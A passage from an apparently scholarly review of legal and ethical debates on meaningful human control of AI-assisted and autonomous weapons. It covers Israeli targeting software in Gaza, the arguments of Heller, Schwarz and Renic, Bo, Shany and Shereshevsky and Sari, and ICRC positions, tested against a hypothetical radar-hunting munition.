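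More time would not have been enough without independent evidence to check. An analyst who spends five hours rereading the phone records that produced a score may repeat the software's mistake. This is why the old rule about human sources mattered, and dropping it probably reduced human control more than the short time per target did. Better design would also have helped. One former official told Dwoskin that senior commanders received intelligence reports with no indication of whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A label would have been easy to add. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs make people verify the software's output themselves, while poor explanations can increase misplaced trust.

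Some errors were in the data, where even an attentive operator might have missed them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Dwoskin reports that one unit estimated how full buildings were by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower and comparing that count with the number of people thought to live in the district. The screen showed green if occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and a commander could then consider bombing. The method did not count children without phones or people whose phones were switched off. A soldier in the unit recognised the problem, so people could understand at least this error.

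Schwarz could answer that all this overlooks how the technology influenced what the military wanted. Analysts produced about 50 new targets in Gaza a year before the introduction of the Gospel, a related program that recommends buildings and other sites. Afterwards the software produced 100 a day, according to a former chief of staff. An army without such software could hardly have planned to find and bomb tens of thousands of junior militants. Abraham's sources say that the army first decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing and then turned to automation because people could not handle the numbers. But the software already existed and may have made the decision seem feasible.

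The senior officer also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he told Abraham. "And that made it easier." Schwarz fears this loss of moral seriousness, which more training in the software's error rates would not restore. But one officer's remark cannot show how common the feeling was, or whether soldiers without the software would have been more restrained.

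Other critics of the bombing attribute it to deliberate policy rather than a loss of control. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Woodcock and Rehak emphasise that people set the threshold, which largely determines how many civilians the software will mark. On either view, people had considerable control over the campaign, but the officers approving individual targets had very little.

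The evidence therefore shows that militaries have strong reasons to buy AI targeting systems for their speed and then to remove the checks that slow them down. It does not show that people cannot control these systems. Schwarz concluded in 2021 that the conditions for moral agency "cannot be ensured", which is more defensible than saying that they can never exist. A stronger claim would need evidence that well-trained operators still miss the software's errors when they have enough time and independent information.

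### A radar hunter with an operator

The radar-hunting munition, as first described, has no data link, so it has no operator who could trust it too much. Schwarz's argument is more relevant to the usual remedy, which is to add a video link like Harop's.

Suppose the screen shows a red box around the radar and a 97 per cent match, with the apartment block at the edge of the picture. The match is probably right, but an operator concentrating on the box may never look for the families next door. That would be an error of omission, a kind the West Point experiment could not test.

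With one munition, the operator has a reasonable chance of avoiding this mistake. The munition can keep circling while the operator studies the block, unless it is low on fuel or the radar is about to guide a missile at an aircraft. Designers could also disable the approval button until the operator has marked each nearby building as empty or inhabited. But if the operator supervised thirty munitions and ten found radars in the same minute, the approval would mean little because the operator would have only six seconds for each.

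Without a data link, poor information is a bigger problem than lack of time, because the commander may have hours to study the area before launch. If the power is out and most phones in the district are dead, software that counts phones could show the block as nearly empty while a dozen families are asleep inside. The commander could study that screen all afternoon without learning they were there, but a drone survey or a few calls to the building might reveal them.

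## Kevin Jon Heller: the usual reasons for requiring a human are weak

Schwarz doubts that people can supervise AI targeting systems properly, but she still thinks it matters that a person makes the decision to kill. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, asks why it should matter. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that nearly all critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers fall far short of this, and Heller expects machines to eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

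### The moral reasons for a human decision

Some critics think a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision". Heller answers, much as McFarland does, that the people who chose what kinds of target the weapon would attack made that decision, and that the weapon itself decides nothing.

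In 2018 the Red Cross put the objection more carefully, saying that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when, and so arguably does not apply their intent to each attack. Heller replies that armed forces have used such weapons for decades with little ethical protest. A helicopter crew that picks up a sonar contact can fire a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, lay in deep water and fired a torpedo when it recognised the sound of a Soviet submarine. Infantry also shoot at places where they suspect an enemy is present, to make him move or fire back. These are good precedents for attacking an unidentified target, though the two naval weapons operate where there are few civilians, which may be one reason hardly anyone objected.

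Other critics say that killing is ethical only if the killer bears a psychological burden or risks death. Heller thinks soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive and have little time to think about the value of life. He cites studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. He also cites a drone pilot who said remote fighting was "like a video game". If ethical killing required personal risk, high-altitude bombing and sniping would be unethical too.

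The remaining moral objection concerns human dignity. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post, describes one version that draws on Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. On this view, a weapon that matches people against a profile reduces them to data. Heller replies that the crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet knows no more about the individuals below, and that most American drone killings were "signature strikes" on men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose names nobody knew. He also doubts that victims care whether a person or a machine chose the target. Someone under a falling missile cannot tell, and a soldier's bullet or flamethrower may kill more slowly.

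Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer explain in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) why campaigners should rely on dignity anyway. If the only problem were that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, better sensors would solve it, and nobody would have a reason to object to machines killing combatants. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow says in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of his own argument from respect depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, convention largely determines what counts as disrespect. That need not defeat the objection, because the law already enforces some conventions of respect. For example, it forbids armies to mutilate the enemy's dead, although this rule saves no lives.

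Heller's deeper complaint is that such objections would prohibit autonomous weapons even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. Amoroso and colleagues accepted this in 2018, when they wrote that no technical improvement could override the moral reason to forbid such weapons. Heller admits he cannot refute someone who holds this view, but he thinks most people would prefer the weapon that killed fewer innocent people. Such a preference would count against Amoroso and Tamburrini's claim that a moral agent must make the decision, but would not disprove it.

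### What the law asks an attacker to recognise

Critics also argue that attackers must understand people to obey the law. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that distinguishing targets depends on judging their intentions, which may require a soldier with emotions. Heller answers that the law usually depends on what an attacker can see. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target even when asleep. Someone who wants to surrender is protected only after showing it, such as by raising their hands or waving a white flag. Software can learn to recognise uniforms and raised hands. It might fail to spot a false surrender, but false surrenders have deceived human soldiers for centuries, and a machine with no fear for itself could wait longer before firing.

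Civilians are harder to judge, because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks software might be better than the soldier at recognising that the guns are toys, and could translate the mother's shouts. But he accepts that if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a person would more easily understand that the children are playing.

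Heller concedes more on proportionality. Developers could program a weapon with existing military methods for estimating civilian harm, but he agrees that machines will struggle to assess military advantage in some environments. For example, the value of destroying a bridge depends on the rest of the campaign, about which the weapon may have no information. This limits his case a good deal, because attackers must weigh proportionality whenever civilians may be near a target.

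Heller makes three arguments about compassion. First, the law does not require it, since a soldier who shoots a lawful target without pity breaks no rule. Second, its benefits are smaller than the harm done by anger and stress, and anyone who counts the people soldiers spare must also count the civilians they kill on purpose. Third, compassion can have bad results, because an enemy whom a soldier spares may kill someone the next day.

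### How soldiers decide

Most of Heller's evidence about soldiers comes from cognitive psychology. People cling to the first estimate they hear (anchoring), look for information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), rely on stereotypes and are too confident. Lack of sleep, stress and too much information make their decisions worse. He cites research that found training in statistical reasoning had some success on simple tasks but had rarely been tested in complex situations. He also uses misidentification figures from Iraq and Afghanistan to show that trained soldiers often get targets wrong.

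This is good evidence against the imaginary soldier, but it is less relevant to the debate about human control because much of it concerns people who are tired and frightened in combat. Ekelhof's targeting staff work in offices, often months before an attack, and a commander who sets a weapon's search area may have hours to think. Fear and noise affect them much less, but anchoring and confirmation bias can still mislead them. For instance, if an early report describes a building as a command post, everyone may interpret later reports to fit that description.

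### What follows for human control

Heller discusses meaningful human control by name in only about eight pages of a long article. He calls it an "undesirable solution" and prefers "meaningful human certification", a term Cummings proposed in 2019. Human supervision of the weapon does not reassure him, because people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. He writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to complying with the law.

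If Heller is right, states should require human control only where it makes unlawful attacks less likely, and they could use an autonomous weapon in any kind of fighting where it complied with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He goes further and says that the duty of constant care would oblige a state to use the weapon if it reduced civilian casualties. Hua reaches a similar conclusion.

His comparison leaves out machines supervised by humans. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 10 of 100 cases, a machine does so in 4, and the same machine with a supervisor does so in 2. Heller's argument would justify choosing the machine over the soldiers, but not rejecting the supervisor. Supervisors might instead increase the machine's errors, say to 6, as Hua feared. Evidence about soldiers who fight without the machine can't show which is more likely.

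The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that weapons that keep soldiers out of danger, and perhaps also spare civilians, may make it easier for democracies to go to war. This has little to do with control, and he regards it as an objection to modern warfare in general, because most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Schwarz and Renic: what the machine replaces

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published an online symposium on Heller's article. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic say that he overstates what critics believe. Critics object because a machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement, and they can object to this without thinking that the machine decides as a person does. Schwarz and Renic add that few critics think killing is legitimate only if the killer risks death. Heller had quoted scholars who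 come close to saying so, but refuting them does not answer the objection about the human role.

Schwarz and Renic also reject his precedents. They argue that the Mark 46 and the CAPTOR look for a narrow class of object, whereas the systems that worry most critics would use AI to identify targets by a much broader set of characteristics. They also argue that a soldier who fires at a suspected position still understands what it means to kill someone. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller does not answer the point about old and new weapons, but he does ask why understanding what it means to kill should make war any less violent. The question is fair, because Schwarz and Renic predict that autonomous weapons will make war less humane, but it does not address their other claim, that a human should make the decision to kill whatever the effect on casualties.

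Schwarz and Renic's objections to Heller's evidence about machines are stronger. Heller had cited a Chinese company's software that sorted pictures of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a threat detector that recognised certain weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic report that the second figure came from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Heller concedes that readers should take corporate claims "with a large grain of salt".

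Even a true accuracy rate of 95 per cent might be far too low. If 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 carry guns, and a system is right about 95 per cent of both the armed and the unarmed, it will identify as armed nine or ten people with guns and about fifty without. A soldier with the same accuracy would make as many mistakes but take much longer to check the crowd.

Schwarz and Renic insist on judging weapons by how armed forces use them, and they think militaries want these systems mainly for speed. They quote a report that users of Project Maven's software could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Heller's standard compares how well people and machines comply with the law in a given situation, so it can miss the effect of carrying out more attacks. If a machine made half as many mistakes per attack but allowed an army to attack three times as many targets, the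 total number of mistakes would rise by half. Heller replies to a similar worry about speed and scale by discussing automation bias, but he doesn't address this problem.

He has a better answer on testing. Schwarz and Renic point out that developers often test AI on limited or unsuitable data, so they may learn little about how it would perform on a battlefield. Heller replies that no army can train soldiers for every situation either. Machines can practise far more often, and nobody has to make them fear death for the exercise to be realistic. But if a thousand weapons run the same software, they may all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand soldiers would probably not.

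Heller also asks whether a dead civilian would care that a machine's error was unpredictable while a soldier's was predictable. The civilian would not care, but whether the error was predictable matters to a commander who relies on the kind of limits Wood describes.

### Bo: people and machines work together

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks Heller is wrong to compare humans with machines. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she argues that militaries mostly combine the two. Workers label the data, programmers train the software, the software proposes a target and an officer approves it. If that officer attacks a school, the mistake may be what Kwik calls a forced error, one that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. It would be misleading to count it as either a human error or a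 machine error.

Heller agrees that researchers should study such teams, but says that some states will use autonomous weapons simply to replace soldiers. His example is a Ukrainian quadcopter that flies itself after locking onto its target. This replaces the pilot only for the last part of the flight, so it does not fully replace a soldier. He also says that software that proposes targets may help people choose better, but that this is an empirical question.

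Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapons. This again leaves out the possibility that a supervisor would improve a weapon that is already fairly trustworthy, so it does not answer Bo's point about teams.

Bo also objects that nobody can compare error rates without statistics on human targeting, which are lacking. States have not agreed on how many errors are acceptable either. Heller replies that psychologists can estimate how people would behave in combat, and that extensive figures exist on how accurately soldiers shoot. But those figures don't show whether soldiers aimed at the right people. The psychologists' experiments are more relevant, but they cannot show how often a targeting staff picks the wrong building.

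Heller still recommends comparing machines with soldiers in particular combat situations, as he and Trabucco did in *Beyond the Ban* (2022). He expects autonomous weapons to do well in the air and at sea long before they can fight in cities, if they ever can. He also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, whereas *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), published in *Ethics and Armed Forces*, puts it on those who want a ban. If Bo is right that the figures on human error do not exist, states could seldom meet Heller's burden, and his rule would permit far fewer weapons than the tone of his article suggests.

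Bo and Heller disagree most directly about the law. Bo says that distinction and proportionality require judgements about context, beyond recognising objects. Heller answers that humanitarian law has a "machine logic", because it divides people into combatants and civilians, or fighting and surrendering, mostly by what they visibly do. This reply is strong for uniforms, tanks and white flags, but it does not work for proportionality, because nobody can see whether expected harm is excessive. Heller had accepted in 2023 that judging proportionality would be difficult for machines. He also complains that Bo's only example is a vehicle mistaken for a tank, but she took the tank example from his own article, where it illustrated an honest mistake.

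Heller does not address the later part of Bo's reply, on the accountability gap. There, she expects courts to look less at whether someone intended to kill civilians and more at whether they knew the risks or failed to supervise the weapon.

Heller ends by saying that his prediction, unlike his critics' faith in humanity, is falsifiable. His claims about particular weapons and situations can be tested. But a prediction that machines will outperform soldiers "one day" has no deadline, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

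### Shany and Shereshevsky: machines that always obey

Heller asks his critics what moral objection would remain if machines complied with the law better than soldiers. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), law professors at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of Haifa, try to answer him. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey humanitarian law at least as well as people do. They define meaningful human control as a person's ability to approve or veto an attack while the weapon is engaging its target.

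One argument for requiring a human starts from the fact that humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had in his sights an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not, because when you see such a man "you don't feel like shooting at him". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several stories like this. A weapon that attacks everyone who fits its target profile would have killed the soldier Orwell spared.

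Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that perfect obedience could make war worse, because soldiers use only part of the force the law allows, whereas autonomous weapons might always use all of it against every lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky stress the freedom to choose more than compassion, since a soldier may hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim. They regard this freedom as part of the soldier's dignity, because people need to feel that they shape their own lives. It also matters to the person under attack, who can at least hope that the enemy will hold back.

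They add that the freedom to choose could be outweighed if autonomous weapons caused dramatically less harm than people, and that the argument would weaken if developers built weapons that sometimes showed restraint as people do. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

### From humanitarian law to human rights law

Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule in humanitarian law that requires human control. They consider the Martens clause as a possible basis for one. This treaty provision, more than a century old, refers to the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. But a duty based on such general words might have little effect if important states rejected it. It might also encourage military lawyers to use the equally general principle of military necessity to justify new permissions, such as permission to attack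 an armed group's financial assets.

They find more support in human rights law, which protects people from abuses by states and continues to apply in war. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said in a general comment on the right to life that this right includes living with dignity. It added that autonomous weapons without "human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It also said that states should not use such weapons unless they have established that doing so is consistent with the right to life.

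When humanitarian law and human rights law conflict, lawyers normally give priority to the more specific one, which in combat is usually humanitarian law. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the two do not conflict over human control, because humanitarian law neither requires it nor rejects it. Some scholars already turn to human rights law for privacy and data protection in war, since humanitarian law barely covers them. Shany and Shereshevsky would also use it to address the effect of autonomous weapons on dignity.

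The comparison with privacy is the weakest step. Humanitarian law has few rules on data but very detailed rules on whom an attacker may kill and how. A government could reasonably reply that these rules already settle which attacks are lawful, so the lack of a further condition is not a gap. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that human rights law has almost never governed targeting in combat and that the committee raised questions without answering them. They would prefer states to agree on a new rule.

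### Whether the argument survives Heller's objections

Shany and Shereshevsky allow exceptions, so they avoid Heller's complaint about moral rules that forbid a weapon however many lives it would save. They do not say how many lives would justify an exception, so a government would have to decide for itself when machines were "dramatically" better.

They partly answer his point about anger and cruelty, because they defend choice rather than compassion and so do not have to show that soldiers are kind on balance. But the freedom that lets a soldier spare a man in the trench also lets him shoot a prisoner. If machines do obey the law better than soldiers do, keeping people in control means accepting some unlawful deaths to preserve some acts of mercy, and nobody knows how many of each there would be.

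Heller's precedents are a bigger difficulty for the argument. Nobody could spare a submarine's crew once a CAPTOR mine had recognised its sound, so the argument also counts against that mine. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot could have chosen not to release the bombs, but saw only cloud and had no reason to reconsider. Shany and Shereshevsky distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, but officers using a decision-support system such as Lavender were in a similar position to the pilot. They could have refused to approve its targets, but their cursory checks gave them little reason to.

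Machines also probably would not use all the force the law allows. Commanders decide how many weapons to launch and where, and their rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. They could exclude retreating soldiers, for example, from a weapon's target profile. Such limits preserve a good deal of restraint, but commanders cannot foresee every situation in which a soldier might hold fire, such as seeing an enemy holding up his trousers.

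Heller's remark about missiles counts against the argument about the target's hope, since people who cannot tell whether a human or a machine is attacking them have no more reason to hope in one case than in the other. The argument works better for a soldier who meets an armed robot face to face. The loss of the attacker's chance to hold fire is harder to dismiss, because it is real even if the victim never knows about it.

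### The radar and its crew

The radar-hunting munition fits Heller's argument because it attacks equipment. Like the CAPTOR, it looks for one kind of signal, and it can probably identify that signal at least as well as a person. This comparison doesn't cover the apartments, because the planners weigh proportionality, and Heller's evidence about bias applies to those planners. If the first report they read described the district as evacuated, they may discount a later one that mentions lights in the windows.

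The strike may also kill the soldiers who operate the radar. They are lawful targets, but suppose they have come out with their hands raised and left the radar transmitting. Software may be able to recognise surrender, as Heller says, but this munition has only a radio receiver and would dive anyway. He could fairly add that a pilot firing an anti-radar missile from far away would not see the soldiers surrendering either.

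Schwarz and Renic would struggle to use their reply about precedents here, since the munition is closer to the older weapons than to the AI systems that worry them. They could still object that the munition doesn't understand what killing the crew means. Bo would look at the whole arrangement, including the stored radar signal, the map that omitted the apartments and the officer who relied on both.

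For Shany and Shereshevsky, the hardest case is a lawful attack. Suppose the commander knows about the apartments and reasonably concludes that the expected harm is not excessive, because the radar is protecting a major air base. An operator with a video link might see children on a balcony and refuse to attack. Without a link, nobody can make that choice once the munition is in the air, so Shany and Shereshevsky would object to the launch unless it was expected to save a great many lives. Their objection would be much weaker if the radar were unmanned and stood in an empty field, but the people launching the munition do not know which radar it will find.

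## Aurel Sari: the duty to verify targets has parts that fall to different actors

The people who launch a radar-hunting munition do not know which radar it will find, but Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires them to verify the target as far as is feasible. If existing law already made clear how to do that with an autonomous weapon, states might not need a separate rule about human control. Aurel Sari's working paper *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (University of Exeter, 2026) examines what the duty requires.

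Sari writes about how weapons select targets and how people verify them, and he offers no theory of meaningful human control. His conclusion includes the phrase among several notions he calls "essential for framing the analysis" but that mostly give little guidance in a particular case. He is harsher about "context-appropriate" human involvement, the idea in the chair's drafts. He writes that it will remain "an empty shell" until states say which tasks a machine may take over and under what conditions.

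The difficulty is timing. If the duty to verify ends at launch, people have to verify a target that nobody has found yet. If it continues after launch, the weapon may have to do some of the verifying, because often no person can.

### "Identify" and "select"

The experts in Geneva faced a version of this problem when they tried to define autonomous weapons. Their first agreed wording, in 2019, referred to autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target". A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage", and the May 2025 draft used only "select and engage". The experts had restored "identify" by December 2025. The June 2026 draft, the latest that Sari discusses, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

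Whether the verbs are joined by "and" or "or" affects how many weapons a treaty would cover. Some delegations wanted "or" because they feared that "and" would create a loophole. If the treaty covered only weapons that did all three things by themselves, a government could have a soldier approve every target the machine proposed, without checking any of them, and say that a person selected them. Other delegations wanted "and" because "or" might cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully.

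Sari finds that delegates used "identify" in at least five senses. It could mean detecting that something is there, matching it against a target profile, or recognising the one target that people sent the weapon to hit. It could also mean the earlier human work of writing the profile, or the legal finding that an object is a military objective. The Red Cross treated identification as part of selection in 2015, and in 2025 it proposed separating the two again.

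Sari explains the confusion partly by pointing to NATO's targeting cycle, which Ekelhof described from her fieldwork. Staff learn about possible targets and choose among them over many stages, so neither "identify" nor "select" names a single step, and people perform some of the steps even when a machine performs the last ones. Sari would drop "identify", read "select" broadly and ask who does which part of the selecting.

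He says this would also deal with the soldier who approves everything, but it is hard to see how, since the definition covers only systems that act without human intervention and the soldier still takes one of the steps. To close the loophole, states would have to say how much checking counts as an intervention, which is much the same problem as saying when control is meaningful.

### Four parts of one duty

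The Protocol treats verification as one act. Sari divides it into four:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
2. assessing how reliable the information is
3. classifying the target in law, as a military objective that no other rule protects
4. identifying the particular person or object about to be hit as the one that the attacker has verified, which he calls individuation

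Suppose a drone photographs a long vehicle under a net. An analyst collects the pictures, checks whether they are recent and whether the enemy uses dummies, and concludes that the vehicle is a rocket launcher and therefore a military objective. The next day a pilot flies there and has to make sure that the vehicle below is the launcher and not a lorry parked in its place.

The Protocol expressly mentions only the legal classification. Sari derives the other parts from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military manuals. For example, the first feasible precaution listed in the American manual is a review of the information's accuracy and reliability.

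His argument depends mostly on the difference between a class of objects and a particular object. He points out that deciding that rocket launchers in general are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher. The Protocol refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have looked at particular targets. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo, defended attacks by pointing to the character of the zones they hit. The appeals judges rejected this defence and required a case-by-case decision.

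The duty also lasts until the attack. Britain's manual tells staff to review target lists constantly, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals warn that putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty. NATO's procedure ends with "positive identification", when someone matches the target in the file to the object about to be hit. In the bombing through cloud that Ekelhof describes, this match depended mostly on the programmed coordinates.

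Sari concludes that nobody can completely fulfil the duty to verify targets when they activate an autonomous weapon, because there is no particular object to identify yet. The weapon performs the last part of the duty when it later finds an object.

This seems to describe the steps correctly, but it is less clear that the crew has left a legal duty unfulfilled. Article 57 requires only what is feasible, and Sari stresses that the drafters rejected an absolute duty to *ensure* that targets are military objectives. A crew that does everything feasible before launch, and can do nothing afterwards, may have met its duty even though no person ever identified the particular object. Sari's argument does show that the duty continues after launch if the crew can still learn or do more.

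### Proportionality without a known target

Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. Sari adds that nobody can estimate the civilian harm or the military advantage without knowing where the target is and what is near it. He concludes that if the weapon chooses the target, the proportionality rule applies only after activation.

He sees three ways for an armed force to comply. The weapon can report what it has found and let people make the assessment, which takes time and needs a data link. The weapon can make the assessment itself, which he thinks is beyond current AI. Or designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that there is no such risk to weigh. This requires less advanced technology, but the weapon would abandon many lawful attacks. Avoiding all damage to civilian property, such as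 parked cars, might also be difficult.

The claim that the rule applies only after activation goes too far. Article 57 prohibits planners from deciding to launch an attack if they expect excessive harm, and people can form expectations about a range of possible targets. A commander who knows that half the radars in an area stand beside houses can foresee the risk of excessive harm before the weapon selects one. Sari would not excuse this commander, since he writes that the timing "in no way absolves" those who plan or decide on the attack. But his account requires less of the commander before launch than the Protocol seems to require.

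### Two weapons compared

Sari tests his account on two kinds of weapon, one based on Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that uses a camera and deep learning to recognise targets. Normally the pilot assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows at launch.

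| Part of the duty | Harpy type | SPICE-250 type, searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the radar signatures. The weapon detects signals in the search area. | People supply the target profiles. The weapon searches the area and detects possible targets. |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be. The weapon measures each signal against that threshold. | People set the threshold. The weapon compares each object with features its software has learned. |
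| Classifying the target in law | People decide before launch that hostile radars of this kind are military objectives. | People decide this before launch for both types of target. |
| Identifying the particular target | The weapon does this when it finds a match, and then strikes. | The weapon does this, ranks the targets if there are several, and tracks the chosen one until it strikes. |

Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its transmissions, the same feature that people used to define the target. According to its manufacturer, Harpy also breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The camera-guided weapon has to rely on learned features that may fit a lorry nearly as well as a gun, and it has to keep track of the right object as it moves. Sari writes that if the weapon's software also adjusts the profiles by itself, it becomes hard to say whether the weapon is applying a legal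 classification or making a new one.

People set the threshold in both cases, which is a harder legal decision than the table suggests. Suppose the camera-guided weapon always recognises a gun but mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a gun. In an area with one gun and 40 lorries, about 71 per cent of its matches would be correct, but with 200 lorries only a third would be. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's requires "reasonable certainty". With 40 lorries in the area, the weapon would meet Norway's standard but might not meet France's, and with 200 it would meet neither.

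Sari argues that no fixed level of certainty is right, because the level should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. But in both of his examples, people set the level before launch, when they don't know the advantage or the danger for the particular target. They could set it high enough for the worst case they expect, but they would then forgo some lawful targets.

Measuring a match is also only a small part of assessing reliability. A receiver can register a nearly perfect match with a decoy. An analyst would ask whether the enemy has decoys and where the information came from, and Sari accepts that such judgements are hard to automate.

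### What the radar hunter can verify

The radar-hunting munition closely resembles Sari's Harpy example. Analysts recorded the radar's signal and checked where the recording came from. The commander decided that such radars are military objectives, and technicians set how closely a detected signal must match the recording. The munition completes the verification when it picks up the signal beside the apartment block and dives. The radar is a real enemy radar, so the people and the munition together complete all four parts of the duty.

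None of this protects the dozen families next door, because the harm around a target is a matter of proportionality. In Sari's view, the proportionality assessment cannot be completed until the munition has found its radar, and by then none of his three solutions is available. Without a data link, no person can make the assessment, and the munition's radio receiver can neither make it nor abort the attack because of the apartments.

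Sari says that a weapon must be capable of whatever tasks people delegate to it. This munition lacks the capabilities it would need where civilians may be near a radar, so the commander should send it only where civilians are unlikely to be. A stored map of places to avoid would give the munition a crude way to break off an attack, but only if somebody had marked the apartment block on it.

### The Red Cross: judging every possible strike before launch

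In its 2026 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC takes a stricter view of who must judge an attack. It says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody has to intervene after activation, the ICRC concludes that people must make their assessments by the time they activate the weapon. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and compares this with a landmine treaty that applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

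The user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, at any time and anywhere in the search area. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only within strict limits. It wants states to restrict the time, area and number of strikes, to keep the weapons away from civilians, and to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature.

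The experts had dropped this last restriction from their draft report by August 2026, and the ICRC asked them to restore it in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. A military radar is much less likely to change its status.

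Sari thinks the ICRC's position is self-defeating. If people must make every legal determination before launch, and one of these can only be made about a particular object that nobody has found yet, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Yet the ICRC would prohibit only some of them. He concludes that it should give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. Like McFarland, he finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves the steps of verification for people. He adds that "ceux qui" in the French text is not confined to natural persons, but this is weak support because the drafters had only people in mind.

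The ICRC could answer this, however. Someone can know that every possible target in an area is lawful without knowing which one the weapon will hit. If the only ships in a bay are enemy warships, people have in effect classified whichever one it attacks. Sari could reply that people have then chosen the ships as a group. The June 2026 draft excludes a weapon from the definition if people determine "the specific target or group of targets", so this one would not count as autonomous. That reply is good for ships that somebody has counted, but weaker for open sea where the crew has not seen any ships but has good reason to think that only enemy warships carry the radar. A weapon searching there is autonomous, and a judgement before launch may well be enough.

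For current weapons, Sari's position is closer to the ICRC's than it sounds. The ICRC allows machines to carry out "certain technical tasks" if people judge that the machine's processes are good enough for the attack. Sari allows a machine to apply a classification that people have made, using a threshold they have set. He is right that the ICRC does not say where technical tasks end. Matching a signal, for example, is both a measurement and part of a legal duty.

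The ICRC and Sari would disagree more about a future weapon that could verify targets entirely by itself. The ICRC would still require a person to make the legal determinations. Sari would want people involved where they could verify targets more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. But if human involvement slowed the attack so much that the military advantage "essentially evaporates", he would let the machine perform all four parts. The machine would have to verify targets with enough certainty, and the military benefit would have to outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

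The ICRC's paper is also more useful to the commander who is about to launch the radar hunter, because it discusses loitering weapons that attack radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defences. In such an operation, the commander may value each strike for what it contributes to the whole. If the munition were used on its own, the loss of that one radar would have to justify the danger to the families.

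The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the armed force also has a munition with a video link, whose operator could see the apartments and break off the dive, the law may require it to use that one. So the inability to intervene after launch is not a complete defence, and an investigator would also ask why the commander chose that munition.

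### How long an assessment lasts

Five years earlier, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had set out the problem of timing in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. They asked how far in advance people may assess an attack, when they may assume the assessment is still valid after activation, and whether they must renew it while the weapon operates. States had hardly begun to answer in detail. Most seemed to think it depends on the place, and that people must make the assessment closer to the strike in a busy or unpredictable area.

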